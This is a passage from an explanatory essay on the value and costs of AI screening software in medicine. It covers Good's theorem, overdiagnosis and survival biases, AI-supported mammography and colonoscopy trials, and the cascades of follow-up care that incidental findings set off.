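Nearly all these scores are calculations of what would have happened. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* (Raja and Reddy, 2026) found that 49 of 58 studies of AI for bone disease were retrospective. Net benefit also assumes that doctors act on every flagged patient and no one else, and the standard formula leaves out the time spent reading flags.

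### Good's theorem

A score of −0.003 at a base rate of 1% is a reason not to act on the software's flags, but not a reason to avoid running it. A doctor who ran the software, saw 585 flags and correctly acted on none of them would score 0, the same as a doctor who never ran it.

The statistician I. J. Good proved this in general in 1967. For an ideal decision maker, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found an earlier version in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another to a 1931 paper.

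The proof is short. Someone who decides before seeing the result must choose one action for every case. Someone who decides afterwards can choose the best action for each result separately, and is still free to choose the same one each time. The second person therefore has every option the first one had, and some more. In symbols, if g(k, j) is the expected value of action j when the result is k, weighted by the probability of k, then

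Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

If the good done by treating one true case counts as 1, then for the 10,000 scans at a base rate of 5%, treating the flagged patients is worth 331. Treating the unflagged ones is worth −2,206 because nearly all of them are healthy. Without the software, the doctor must treat everybody or nobody, and treating nobody is better, for a total of 0. With it, she treats only the flagged patients, for a total of 331. At a base rate of 1%, treating the flagged patients is worth −34 and treating the others is worth −2,341, so she treats neither group and the total is 0 with or without the software.

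### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

Good's theorem is about free information, but reading a flag takes someone's time. If opening and dismissing a flag takes five minutes, the 585 flags at a base rate of 1% take almost 49 hours, and at a threshold of 20% none of that work changes what is done. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) includes a proof that an extra laboratory measurement can't have negative value before costs, but can once the cost and the delay are subtracted.

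Results can also harm patients by worrying them. Harvard Health's *What to do about incidental findings* warns that such findings can bring "a great deal of anxiety". The theorem assumes that learning a result doesn't itself make any outcome better or worse. This is false for a woman who is told that she has a 15% chance of cancer and that her doctor will do nothing about it. Even if her doctor is right to do nothing, she is worse off than if the software had never run.

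Defenders of the theorem have a standard answer to such cases, which Wheeler sets out in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. They say that the apparent exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, and that once this cost is counted, the problem is an ordinary trade-off between a better choice and the cost of making it. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but in practice a hospital still has to work out whether the benefit outweighs the cost.

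Another difficulty is that a recorded finding can be hard to ignore. Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the actions available after the experiment are equivalent to those available before it. He illustrates the exception with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it can't be used when it is needed. Something similar happens when a radiologist records a spot on the liver. Doing nothing about the spot then becomes a decision that someone has to make, and that person may have to defend it in court if the patient later falls ill.

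In the extreme case, doing nothing is no longer an option. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can hurt cautious decision makers, who work with a range of probabilities and judge each choice by its worst case, only if they have to act on it. The same problem arises with ordinary probabilities in the scan example, where a clinic whose rules require a biopsy after every flag can't avoid the −0.003.

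Good's decision maker also has to be sure of responding sensibly. Without that certainty, it can be rational to avoid information that is free and useful, as Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Ann may bet on the second toss of a coin that might be biased either way, and she can watch the first toss before she bets. If it lands heads, she should think heads has a two-in-three chance next time and make a modest bet, which gains a third of a dollar on average. But she might overreact, become 90% confident of heads and make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. With a two-in-three chance of heads, that bet loses $2 on average. If Ann thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that she will overreact, she should not watch the first toss.

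Neth applies this to medical tests. A marker in someone's blood may have risen since last year but still be in the normal range. The patient or the doctor may mistake random variation for a trend and order an unnecessary test. At a base rate of 1%, the scans are a worse case than the coin because a flag is of no use, so any chance that somebody will act on it makes running the software worse than leaving it off.

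Good himself pointed out in 1974 that the argument also doesn't work when one person decides whether somebody else should get more information, a limit Neth mentions only in a footnote. This is normal in a hospital, where a committee switches the software on, a radiologist sees the flag, another doctor orders the biopsy and the patient has it. The committee may be certain of its own good sense, but it has to predict how everyone else will behave.

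### Keep looking and fix the response

If the harm comes from what people do with findings, one can argue that people should keep looking but change how they respond. Robbie Ostrow, who once ran the software team at a company working on full-body MRI, makes this case in *Stop Fearing Incidental Findings*. Ostrow complains that a newspaper reported the American College of Radiology as saying that incidental findings "require" extensive follow-up, when the college had said only that they could result in it. The difference is crucial to Ostrow because follow-up is a habit, and doctors could replace it with a rule that they act only if the disease is more likely to harm the patient than the follow-up is.

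Ostrow imagines a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A test for it has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 90%, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease. If the confirming procedure kills one patient in a thousand, nobody should undergo it unless the disease kills more than one in ten of the people who have it. This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule, measured in deaths. Ostrow wants laboratories to report the 1% and stop calling such results "positive". He also wants doctors to compare each scan with the patient's earlier ones. A cyst that hasn't changed in twenty years is probably harmless, so the old scans could spare the patient an operation.

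The objection is logically correct. It applies Good's theorem to medicine, and it is a mistake to argue against looking by treating every follow-up as an unavoidable result of the scan. But fixing the response gains less than it seems to. At a base rate of 1%, a clinic that learns to ignore the flags improves its score from −0.003 to 0, and it could have scored 0 and saved 49 hours by leaving the software off. Looking is worth the trouble only if some of the results justify doing something.

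Better reporting can sometimes bring this about. Software usually calculates a score and then converts it to a yes or no. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring of the 585 flagged patients include 50 of the true cases. Half of those flags are right, well above the 20% threshold, and acting on them alone scores about +0.004. A doctor who sees only "positive" can't tell which patients are in that group.

The objection therefore succeeds when some results would cross the threshold, when somebody has set the threshold and the follow-up before the first flag arrives, and when the people who receive the other results can ignore them. The benefit of the useful results must also outweigh the effort of reading all the results and the worry they cause. Bone density in older women comes close to meeting these conditions. A spot on the liver falls much further short, because hardly anyone can say in advance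 which spots to ignore, and a doctor who ignores the wrong one will be held responsible. Ostrow concedes that malpractice law doesn't suit this way of thinking and offers no easy solution.

The argument from old scans is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's self-control. A hospital can store a measurement without reporting it, and a doctor can look it up years later if the patient develops a pain it might help explain. Until then, nobody has to read it or worry about it. But the hospital can get most of this benefit by keeping the scan and running the software on it when a doctor needs the measurement.

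## Counting true findings that do no good

Positive predictive value and net benefit both count every correct flag as a success. But some correct flags are overdiagnoses of disease that would never have troubled the patient. Patients treated for such disease go through the same surgery, drugs and worry as patients treated after a false positive, and benefit just as little.

At a base rate of 5%, the example software flags 450 true cases and 475 healthy people per 10,000, and its net benefit at a threshold of 20% is +0.033. Suppose that 30% of the true cases, or 135 people, have a harmless form of the disease. Treatment can only harm them, as it can only harm the healthy people, so acting on the flags helps 315 people and harms 610. The net benefit falls by half, to about +0.016. If 59% of the true cases were harmless, acting on the flags would be no better than ignoring them.

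The harm begins with the diagnosis. Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025), in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, point out that being diagnosed turns a healthy person into a patient, which causes fear and sometimes trouble getting insurance. Treatment adds its own risks. Radiotherapy for breast cancer, for example, raises the risk of dying from heart disease. Doctors can instead watch a tumour without treating it, but that means years of repeat tests, and many of these patients are eventually treated anyway.

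A more accurate test doesn't prevent overdiagnosis. Further tests will usually clear a patient who had a false positive, but a biopsy of a harmless cancer will confirm that it is cancer. Software that gets better at finding small tumours may therefore raise fewer false alarms and still cause more overdiagnosis.

### Why survival figures flatter screening

Patients whose cancer was found by screening live longer after diagnosis, but they would do so even if screening saved nobody. Survival time after diagnosis therefore doesn't show that a test saves lives, though people often judge tests by it.

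*Lead time* is the amount by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70, so that he lives three years after diagnosis. If a scan finds the cancer at 63 and treatment makes no difference, he still dies at 70. The scan only gives him four more years of knowing he has cancer, but his survival after diagnosis rises from three years to seven. Because of this *lead-time bias*, screening a group of such men would raise their five-year survival from 0% to 100% without anyone living longer.

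*Length bias* arises because slow disease is easier to catch. Suppose that 100 people a year develop a fast cancer, which a scan can detect for six months before symptoms begin, and another 100 develop a slow one, which a scan can detect for four years before symptoms. On any day, 50 people have a detectable fast cancer and 400 have a detectable slow one. If everyone had a scan that day, 89% of the cancers found would be slow, although only half of new cancers are. Suppose also that 20% of patients with the fast cancer and 90% of those with the slow one survive for five years, however doctors find it. Five-year survival would be 55% among patients diagnosed from symptoms and 82% among those diagnosed by the scan.

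Overdiagnosis is the extreme case of length bias. If 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 60 are alive ten years later, survival is 60%. If screening also finds 50 harmless cancers, 110 of 150 patients are alive and survival is 73%, even though the same 40 people die.

Counting deaths among everyone offered screening, not only those diagnosed, avoids all of these errors. In randomised trials that counted deaths this way, mammography, which is X-ray screening for breast cancer, cut deaths from the disease by about 15 to 25% (Løberg, Lousdal and colleagues, 2015, *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*). No trial has yet shown that adding AI to mammography prevents further deaths.

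### Measuring what no patient can show

Two women can have tumours that look identical under the microscope. Without treatment, one would die of breast cancer at 70, and the other would die of a stroke at 68 without ever noticing a lump. Both have surgery and recover. The second woman was overdiagnosed, but neither she nor her surgeon can know it, and she may well believe that the mammogram saved her life. Løberg and colleagues explain that no marker separates harmless tumours from dangerous ones, so doctors treat them all.

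Researchers can count true findings that do no good by comparing groups of people, but not by looking at individuals. Suppose researchers randomly assign 20,000 people to two equal groups, screen one group for ten years, then stop and keep counting cancers for another fifteen.

| Cancers diagnosed | Screened group | Unscreened group |
|---|---|---|
| During ten years of screening | 300 | 220 |
| In the next fifteen years | 250 | 300 |
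| Total | 550 | 520 |

When screening stops, the screened group has 80 more diagnosed cancers than the unscreened group. Some of these were diagnosed early, and the difference shrinks as similar cancers in the unscreened group start to cause symptoms. After fifteen years the screened group still has 30 more, and this remaining excess is the estimate of overdiagnosis.

To measure overdiagnosis, a trial would have to leave its control group permanently unscreened and follow both groups until death, or for more than two decades. None of the breast screening trials meets both conditions, according to *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*. The Canadian National Breast Screening Study came fairly close. It compared annual mammography plus physical examination with physical examination alone in women aged 40 to 59. After 25 years, the mammography group still had an excess of invasive cancers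 equal to 22% of those that screening had found.

When there is no trial, researchers can compare diagnoses with deaths across a whole country. Deaths should eventually fall if screening is catching dangerous cancers in time, and rise if the disease is becoming more common. When diagnoses rise sharply and deaths stay flat, most of the extra cases are probably harmless. This evidence is weaker than a trial's, because better treatment could keep deaths flat even if the disease were becoming more common.

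### Thyroid cancer and neuroblastoma

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid as a cheap extra. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while deaths from the disease had hardly changed. Doctors diagnosed more than 40,000 people in 2011, and 300 to 400 people a year died of it.

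Better treatment can't plausibly explain those figures, since it would have had to improve about fifteenfold, at exactly the pace the disease was spreading. Nearly all the patients were treated, and most lost the whole gland and needed hormone tablets for life. Surgery left about 11% of those who had it with damage to the glands that regulate calcium, and about 2% with a paralysed vocal cord. After a group of doctors spoke out against the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by roughly a third within a year. Less scanning would not have made a real epidemic recede.

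Screening for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, was quicker to evaluate because most cases that will cause symptoms do so within a few years. The tumours release substances that a urine test can detect, and Japan began testing six-month-old babies nationwide in the mid-1980s. Survival among the babies diagnosed this way was excellent, but some neuroblastomas in infants shrink and disappear without treatment.

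In a German study published in 2002, Schilling and colleagues tested screening at about one year of age. Nearly 1.5 million children took part, and the test found 149 tumours. Stage 4 disease, in which cancer has spread to distant parts of the body, was about as common among screened children (3.7 per 100,000) as among children in areas without screening (3.8 per 100,000). It should have been less common among screened children if the test was catching dangerous tumours early. Death rates were also similar, at 1.3 and 1.2 per 100,000 respectively. The researchers estimated that screening overdiagnosed about 7 children per 100,000, roughly two-thirds of the cases it found. A study of nearly half a million children born in Quebec also found no fall in deaths, and Japan ended its screening programme.

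### Why estimates for breast screening differ so much

Breast screening is harder to judge because it prevents some deaths but also overdiagnoses some women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that published estimates of overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50%, though a few are lower.

Estimates of overdiagnosis differ partly because they use different denominators. In the invented trial above, the 30 overdiagnosed cancers are 5% of all the cancers in the screened group over 25 years and 10% of the 300 diagnosed during the screening years. If screening found 200 of those 300, they are 15% of the cancers it found. *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* reports that an independent British panel reviewing the real trials put overdiagnosis at 11% of cancers diagnosed in women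 invited to screening. The panel's figure was about 20% when it counted only cancers diagnosed during the screening period, and *Change in effectiveness of mammography screening with decreasing breast cancer mortality* uses that figure. Løberg and colleagues show with Norwegian data that the same excess of cancers can be 19.4%, 27.3% or 45.5%, depending on the age range of the women in the denominator.

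Lead time causes a deeper disagreement. When a screening programme starts, it finds cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed over the next several years, so cancer rates jump even if nobody is overdiagnosed. In the years after screening began in northern and central Italy, researchers found 36.2% more cancers than they had predicted. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* attributes nearly all of that to lead time, leaving an excess of 4.6%.

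It is hard to settle how large the correction should be. *Complexities in the estimation of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish dataset in which invasive breast cancer was 69% more common than expected seven years after screening began. A simple adjustment for lead time reduced the excess to 54% and a more detailed one to 39%, but the paper argues that even 39% is too rough to treat as an estimate of overdiagnosis. Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, object that such corrections remove too much. An overdiagnosed cancer would never have surfaced, so it has no real lead time, and including it inflates the average. For example, if nine tumours would have surfaced after two years and researchers treat a tenth, harmless one as if it would have surfaced after thirty, the average lead time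 is 4.8 years instead of two, and they will mistake real overdiagnosis for early detection.

*Estimation of overdiagnosis using short-term trends and lead time estimates* (Michalopoulos and Duffy, 2016) addresses this objection by estimating lead time only from cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which screening could not have overdiagnosed. It found that 15–17% of screen-detected cancers in Norway were overdiagnosed. For invasive cancers alone the figure was between −2% and 7%, so most of the overdiagnosis was of *in situ* cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. Including those cancers can therefore change a study's estimate substantially. Even for the most common kind, ductal carcinoma in situ, a 2025 model in *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition* gives estimates from 18% to 94%, depending on the definition of overdiagnosis.

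The long-running trials are probably the best guide to overdiagnosis, and they suggest a rate of roughly 10% to 20%, depending on the denominator. The lowest estimates depend on assumptions about tumour growth that nobody can test directly, and many of the highest count some cancers that were only diagnosed earlier. But the trials are few and old, and modern digital mammography finds more in situ cancers than the trials did.

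Estimates differ on how many women are overdiagnosed for each breast cancer death that screening prevents, and the uncertainty matters to a woman deciding whether to be screened. Løberg and colleagues estimate that inviting 1,000 women to screening for twenty years prevents two or three deaths and overdiagnoses 15 women, or about six for each death prevented. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, a 2023 cohort study, estimates 1.25 for each death prevented. *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* uses a Swedish trial and estimates about one for every two deaths prevented.

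### AI that looks harder for breast cancer

Radiologists already look for breast cancer in mammograms, so adding AI doesn't introduce a new search. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists.

The software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read the highest-scoring tenth or so, with the software marking suspicious areas. Radiologists made the final decision on whom to recall for more tests. They recalled only 39% of the women in the software's very highest risk category, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false positives.

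Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that the MASAI trial detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The AI group had 29% more cancers detected, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists and almost the same number of false positives (772 against 765). In Sheffield, the software products that found more tumours than the radiologists also raised more false alarms. MASAI largely avoided that trade-off, at least with a radiologist checking every image.

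The final results concern *interval cancers*, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Many grow fast, so a good screening programme should leave few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial was designed to show that AI reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded. The difference was only 11 women, 82 against 93, and could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes it as 12% fewer interval cancers.

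### 1.4 more found, 0.2 fewer missed

AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced in the following two years. Screen-detected and interval cancers together totaled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a gap of about 1.2 per 1,000, though allowing for chance it could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.2. Random assignment should have made the two groups equally likely to have cancer, so the control group probably had a similar number of undetected cases.

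Two years is too short to tell whether the cancers still hidden in the control group will surface later, which would mean the AI group had earlier diagnoses, or never surface, which would mean it had more overdiagnosis. If there was no overdiagnosis, and the extra cancers would have taken four years on average to surface, with the same chance of surfacing in any month, about 39% of them would have surfaced within two years. Interval cancers would then have fallen by about 0.56 per 1,000. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of −0.28 to 0.70, which includes 0.56, so the trial is compatible with no overdiagnosis. With an average of 2.4 years, the expected fall would be 0.80, which is outside the interval and so fits less well.

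The types of cancer are a better clue. Luminal A has the best outlook of the types of invasive breast cancer.

| Type of cancer | Found at screening, AI v control | Interval cancers, AI v control | Total, AI v control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, more dangerous types | 98 v 77 | 43 v 59 | 141 v 136 |
| Other invasive, mostly luminal A | 172 v 140 | 32 v 30 | 204 v 170 |
| In situ | 68 v 45 | 7 v 4 | 75 v 49 |

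For the more dangerous types, AI-supported reading found 21 more cancers and 16 fewer surfaced later, so the totals with and without AI are nearly equal, as they should be if AI detected cancers earlier. For the other two groups, it found 55 more, with no fall in interval cancers. Almost the whole gap in total cancers therefore consists of types that tend to grow slowly and might surface in five or ten years or not at all. The numbers are small, and the trial wasn't designed for this comparison, but they suggest that AI found some dangerous cancers earlier and also found some cancers that might never have surfaced.

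Hernström and colleagues stress that the software did not increase detection of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most often blamed for overdiagnosis. Each group had three cases. This is reassuring, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, because a harmless cancer is also likely to be small and not to have spread.

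The trial's rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, can't settle the question either. Researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so overdiagnosed cancers raise it. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, produced much stronger evidence by showing a large reduction in interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes how software picked out 1,315 women with normal mammograms but a high predicted risk, some of whom then had an MRI scan. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra scan had either an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, compared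 with 4.8 per 1,000 women who had the scan. The rate of interval cancers alone was 19.4 per 1,000 lower in the MRI group. MRI may also have found harmless cancers, but it clearly found many that would soon have caused trouble.

The next screening rounds in MASAI should help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If the software found cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at later rounds, especially large ones, and the control group's total should catch up. If the gap of 1.2 per 1,000 never closes, about one in five of the cancers found with AI was an additional overdiagnosis.

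This works only if the control group's later mammograms are read without AI. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI, according to Lund University. If it reads the control group's next mammograms, it may find the same kind of harmless cancers there, and the gap would then close even if every extra cancer was overdiagnosed.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, is designed to include 660,000 women and compare ordinary reading with two ways of using AI. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) lists interval cancers within three years and cancers found at the next screening among the trial's outcomes. Enrolment is due to run until November 2028, so the full results for the next screening round can't arrive before late 2031.

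### Polyps in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes polyps, small growths on its lining. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over many years, though most never do. Software can analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the evidence that AI helps doctors spot abnormalities is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have run randomised trials in both.

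The software finds more adenomas, but most of the extra ones are tiny. In a Chinese trial of 1,058 patients that Wang and colleagues published in *Gut* in 2019, the share of patients with at least one adenoma rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Doctors found 185 adenomas of 5 mm or less with the software and 102 without it. They found 77 larger ones with it and 58 without, a difference that could have been chance. With the software, they also found about twice as many hyperplastic polyps, which seldom become cancer.

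Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 trials with more than 18,000 patients in 2023 and found much the same. The share of patients with an adenoma rose from 36% to 44%, but advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not clearly increase. Doctors also removed more polyps that could not become cancer, 0.52 per examination compared with 0.34.

Removing a tiny polyp takes a moment and rarely does harm, so an unnecessary removal is far less serious than an unnecessary breast operation. The larger burden is follow-up, because patients with more adenomas may have to return sooner for another colonoscopy. A modelling study for a guideline panel convened by the *BMJ* estimated that using the software on 10,000 people would prevent about 11 bowel cancers and two deaths over ten years, and lead to about 635 more colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented.

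Three guideline panels reviewed largely the same trials in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The *BMJ* panel made a weak recommendation against routine use, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy suggested using the software.

The disagreement is over whether finding more adenomas prevents more cancer. Earlier studies without AI found that patients of doctors who detect more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, which supports the European view. But those doctors may be more careful in general, and so also better at finding dangerous polyps. Software may not bring the same benefit if most of the extra polyps it finds are tiny.

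The burden also depends on the follow-up rules. Under European guidelines, most patients with up to four small, low-risk adenomas return to ordinary screening, while under American guidelines, patients with three or four have another colonoscopy after three to five years. The same extra polyp can therefore lead to an additional colonoscopy for an American patient but not for a European one.

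## Following a finding through the steps it sets off

Follow-up rules largely determine how much work an extra polyp causes. Many other scan findings have no settled rule, so doctors have to decide after each test whether to order another. Kwee and colleagues describe such a case, that of the 72-year-old woman with the liver spot.

The CT scan of her chest also showed part of her liver, which had a dark spot on it. On an MRI scan, the spot took up no contrast dye, but her doctors couldn't rule out cancer, so they sent her to a specialist liver centre. Two ultrasound-guided biopsies gave no answer, and neither did a nuclear-medicine scan of her liver and bile ducts. She then had four more MRI scans. After three years the spot hadn't changed, and her doctors concluded that it was benign.

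Each step made sense given the one before. Suppose her doctors put the chance of cancer at 5% and wanted it below 1% before they stopped. If an inconclusive biopsy is as likely with a harmless spot as with a cancer, by Bayes' rule it leaves the chance at 5%, and the reason to test again is as strong as before. Her doctors settled the question only by waiting to see whether the spot grew, as a cancer probably would have. They could have skipped the biopsies and repeated the MRI after a few months, but if the spot had been cancer, she might have lost the chance of a cure during the wait.

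The same article describes a 62-year-old woman who had a scan for a suspected stroke. Unclear spots in her spine led to a PET/CT scan to look for cancer and an MRI six months later. A 32-year-old woman with headaches had two biopsies of a lump below her skull. Neither woman turned out to have anything dangerous. Kwee and colleagues picked these cases to support their argument, so the cases illustrate what a cascade can involve but not how often one happens.

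### How often scans turn something up

*Incidental Findings and Low-Value Care* (Davenport, 2023) estimates that 15–30% of all diagnostic imaging and 20–40% of CT examinations show at least one incidental finding. The rate varies widely by type of scan. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues, 2018) combined 20 systematic reviews covering 240 studies and about 627,000 patients. Incidental findings appeared on 45% of chest CTs, 34% of heart MRIs, 22% of brain MRIs and 2% of whole-body PET scans.

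The share of findings that proved to be cancer varied even more between organs.

| Where the finding was | Share that was cancer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 42% | 31–54% |
| Ovary | 28% | 11–48% |
| Thyroid | 28% | 20–37% |
| Colon | 17% | 12–21% |
| Prostate | 11% | 1–28% |
| Parotid (a salivary gland) | 5% | 2–10% |
| Adrenal gland | under 1% | 0–0.5% |
| Brain | under 1% | close to 0% |

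The rows for the colon, prostate and parotid include patients who had already had cancer, which may raise the figures. The liver isn't in the table because O'Sullivan and colleagues found no systematic review of what becomes of incidental findings there. A doctor looking at a spot like the 72-year-old's had no pooled figure for estimating the chance of cancer.

Most of these averages combine studies with very different results, partly because radiologists have no agreed definition of an incidental finding. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* counted only findings that might be serious, and its figure for brain MRI was about a tenth of the 22% above. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* cites a meta-analysis of nearly 28,000 adults without symptoms, in which 3.9% had a potentially serious finding on a brain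 or body MRI. Including findings of uncertain seriousness raised the share to 12.8%. Anyone setting up software to report incidental findings has to choose a definition, and the choice can change the number of flags severalfold.

Many more findings need investigation than turn out to be cancer. In one of the reviews that O'Sullivan and colleagues used, 917 incidental findings on chest CTs (28%) needed further tests and 19 (0.6%) were definitely malignant, so about 48 needed tests for each definite cancer. At a hospital in Saudi Arabia, *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography* found something incidental on about one scan in five, and doctors referred a third of those patients, or roughly one in 15 of everyone scanned, for further evaluation.

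### What a cheap test sets off

To measure what a test sets off, researchers need to compare people who had it with similar people who didn't. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison among Americans having cataract surgery. Some doctors order an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before the operation, despite strong evidence that routine testing doesn't make it safer. An ECG cost only about $50, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a software analysis that costs almost nothing to run.

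Ganguli and colleagues used insurance claims from 110,183 people aged 66 and over with no known heart disease. About 12,400 of them had an ECG before surgery. In the next 90 days, 15.9% of this group had at least one heart-related test, visit, treatment or other event that the ECG might have prompted. Because many people of that age see a heart specialist anyway, the researchers compared this group with the people who had no ECG, adjusting for age, illness and other differences. They attributed 5 to 11 extra events to every 100 ECGs. Most were further tests, but there were also 1.4 extra first visits to a cardiologist, 1.2 new heart diagnoses and 0.3 treatments per 100 people.

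The extra care cost up to $565 for each person who had an ECG, more than ten times the price of the ECG. Across Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, it cost about $35 million a year, on top of $3.3 million for the ECGs.

That ratio may be too high, because doctors may have ordered ECGs for patients whose hearts they were already worried about, without recording the reason. Total medical spending was $1,707 higher per person in the ECG group, three times the difference in heart-related spending. Either the cascades spread further than the researchers could trace, or these patients were sicker to begin with. The claims data also don't show whether the follow-up helped or hurt anyone. Even if the real ratio was half as large, follow-up care made up most of the cost.

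The odds of a cascade were also 26% higher when a heart specialist did the ECG than when a primary care doctor did, and slightly higher in areas with more cardiologists. Two hospitals that run the same software could therefore see quite different amounts of follow-up. Such tests are common. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, found that 19% of 75,275 older Americans had at least one routine ECG, urine test or thyroid test at a yearly wellness visit.

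The national survey of physicians asked about worry and wasted time, which insurance claims leave out. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* analysed 376 replies from the 991 doctors invited. Of the doctors who replied, 91% had seen a cascade uncover something important and treatable, and 94% had seen one that did not. Fruitless cascades were more frequent, with 31% of doctors seeing them at least monthly, compared with 15% for useful ones.

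Most of the doctors (87%) said that cascades had harmed their patients. The most common harms were psychological (68%), the burden of treatment (65%) and expense (58%), and 16% reported physical harm. Many doctors (69%) also said that they had wasted time and effort themselves.

Cascades often caused harm even when they found something important. When doctors described their most recent cascade, they reported harm to the patient or themselves in 82% of those that found something important and 87% of those that didn't. "Harm" here is broad enough to include a doctor's frustration, and people tend to remember upsetting cases. Still, the answers suggest that a hospital assessing the harm from cascades needs to include the useful ones as well as the fruitless ones.

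### The follow-up programme at Duke

At Duke University, staff called navigators pass on unexpected findings. According to Duke Radiology's *FAQs Unexpected Findings* (2022), a report with such a finding has a red exclamation mark in the patient's chart. If the finding isn't urgent, it goes into a queue, and a navigator documents that both the doctor and the patient have been told.

Schwartz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed a year of this work in *Electronic Health Record Closed-Loop Communication Program for Unexpected Nonemergent Findings*. The programme handled 3,542 examinations. Nearly all the patients and doctors concerned received the news, patients after a median of 12 days. The findings led to 2,127 further scans and 1,078 referrals, or about six scans and three referrals for every ten examinations.

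How much good this did depends on how many of the findings were cancer. If 11% of them led to a cancer diagnosis, as RSNA reported, there were about 390 cancers, or one for every five or six extra scans. But the study's abstract calls the same 11% "potential neoplasms", meaning suspected tumours, some of which were probably benign. The trade-journal review *Managing Incidental Findings* gives a cancer rate of 2.3–4.5% among findings that complete follow-up. At that rate, Duke's 3,542 examinations would have led to 80 to 160 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 13 to 27 extra scans. The true number may well lie between the two estimates, because Duke's radiologists were very selective about which findings they passed on.

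Radiologists sent the navigators only 0.5% of the 749,649 examinations done that year. If 15–30% of those examinations showed something incidental, as Davenport's figures suggest, the navigators received roughly one in every 30 to 60 of the examinations with incidental findings. Radiologists reported emergencies directly to the patient's doctor and probably described many minor findings in the ordinary report, but they must also have decided that a great many needed no special attention. Software that flags everything it detects does not filter findings this way. If it sent the navigators even a tenth of all incidental findings, they would have 11,000 to 22,000 cases a year, three to six times as many as they handled.

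In a survey, 63 of 71 radiologists found the programme useful, but only 28 of 43 doctors who received the findings did. The survey was small, but the difference is unsurprising because the programme takes a task away from radiologists and gives the other doctors a new one.

### Why a cancer diagnosis is not yet a benefit

Even 390 confirmed cancers would not mean that 390 patients benefited, because some may have been overdiagnosed and others may have been just as treatable later. The Duke study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether anyone lived longer.

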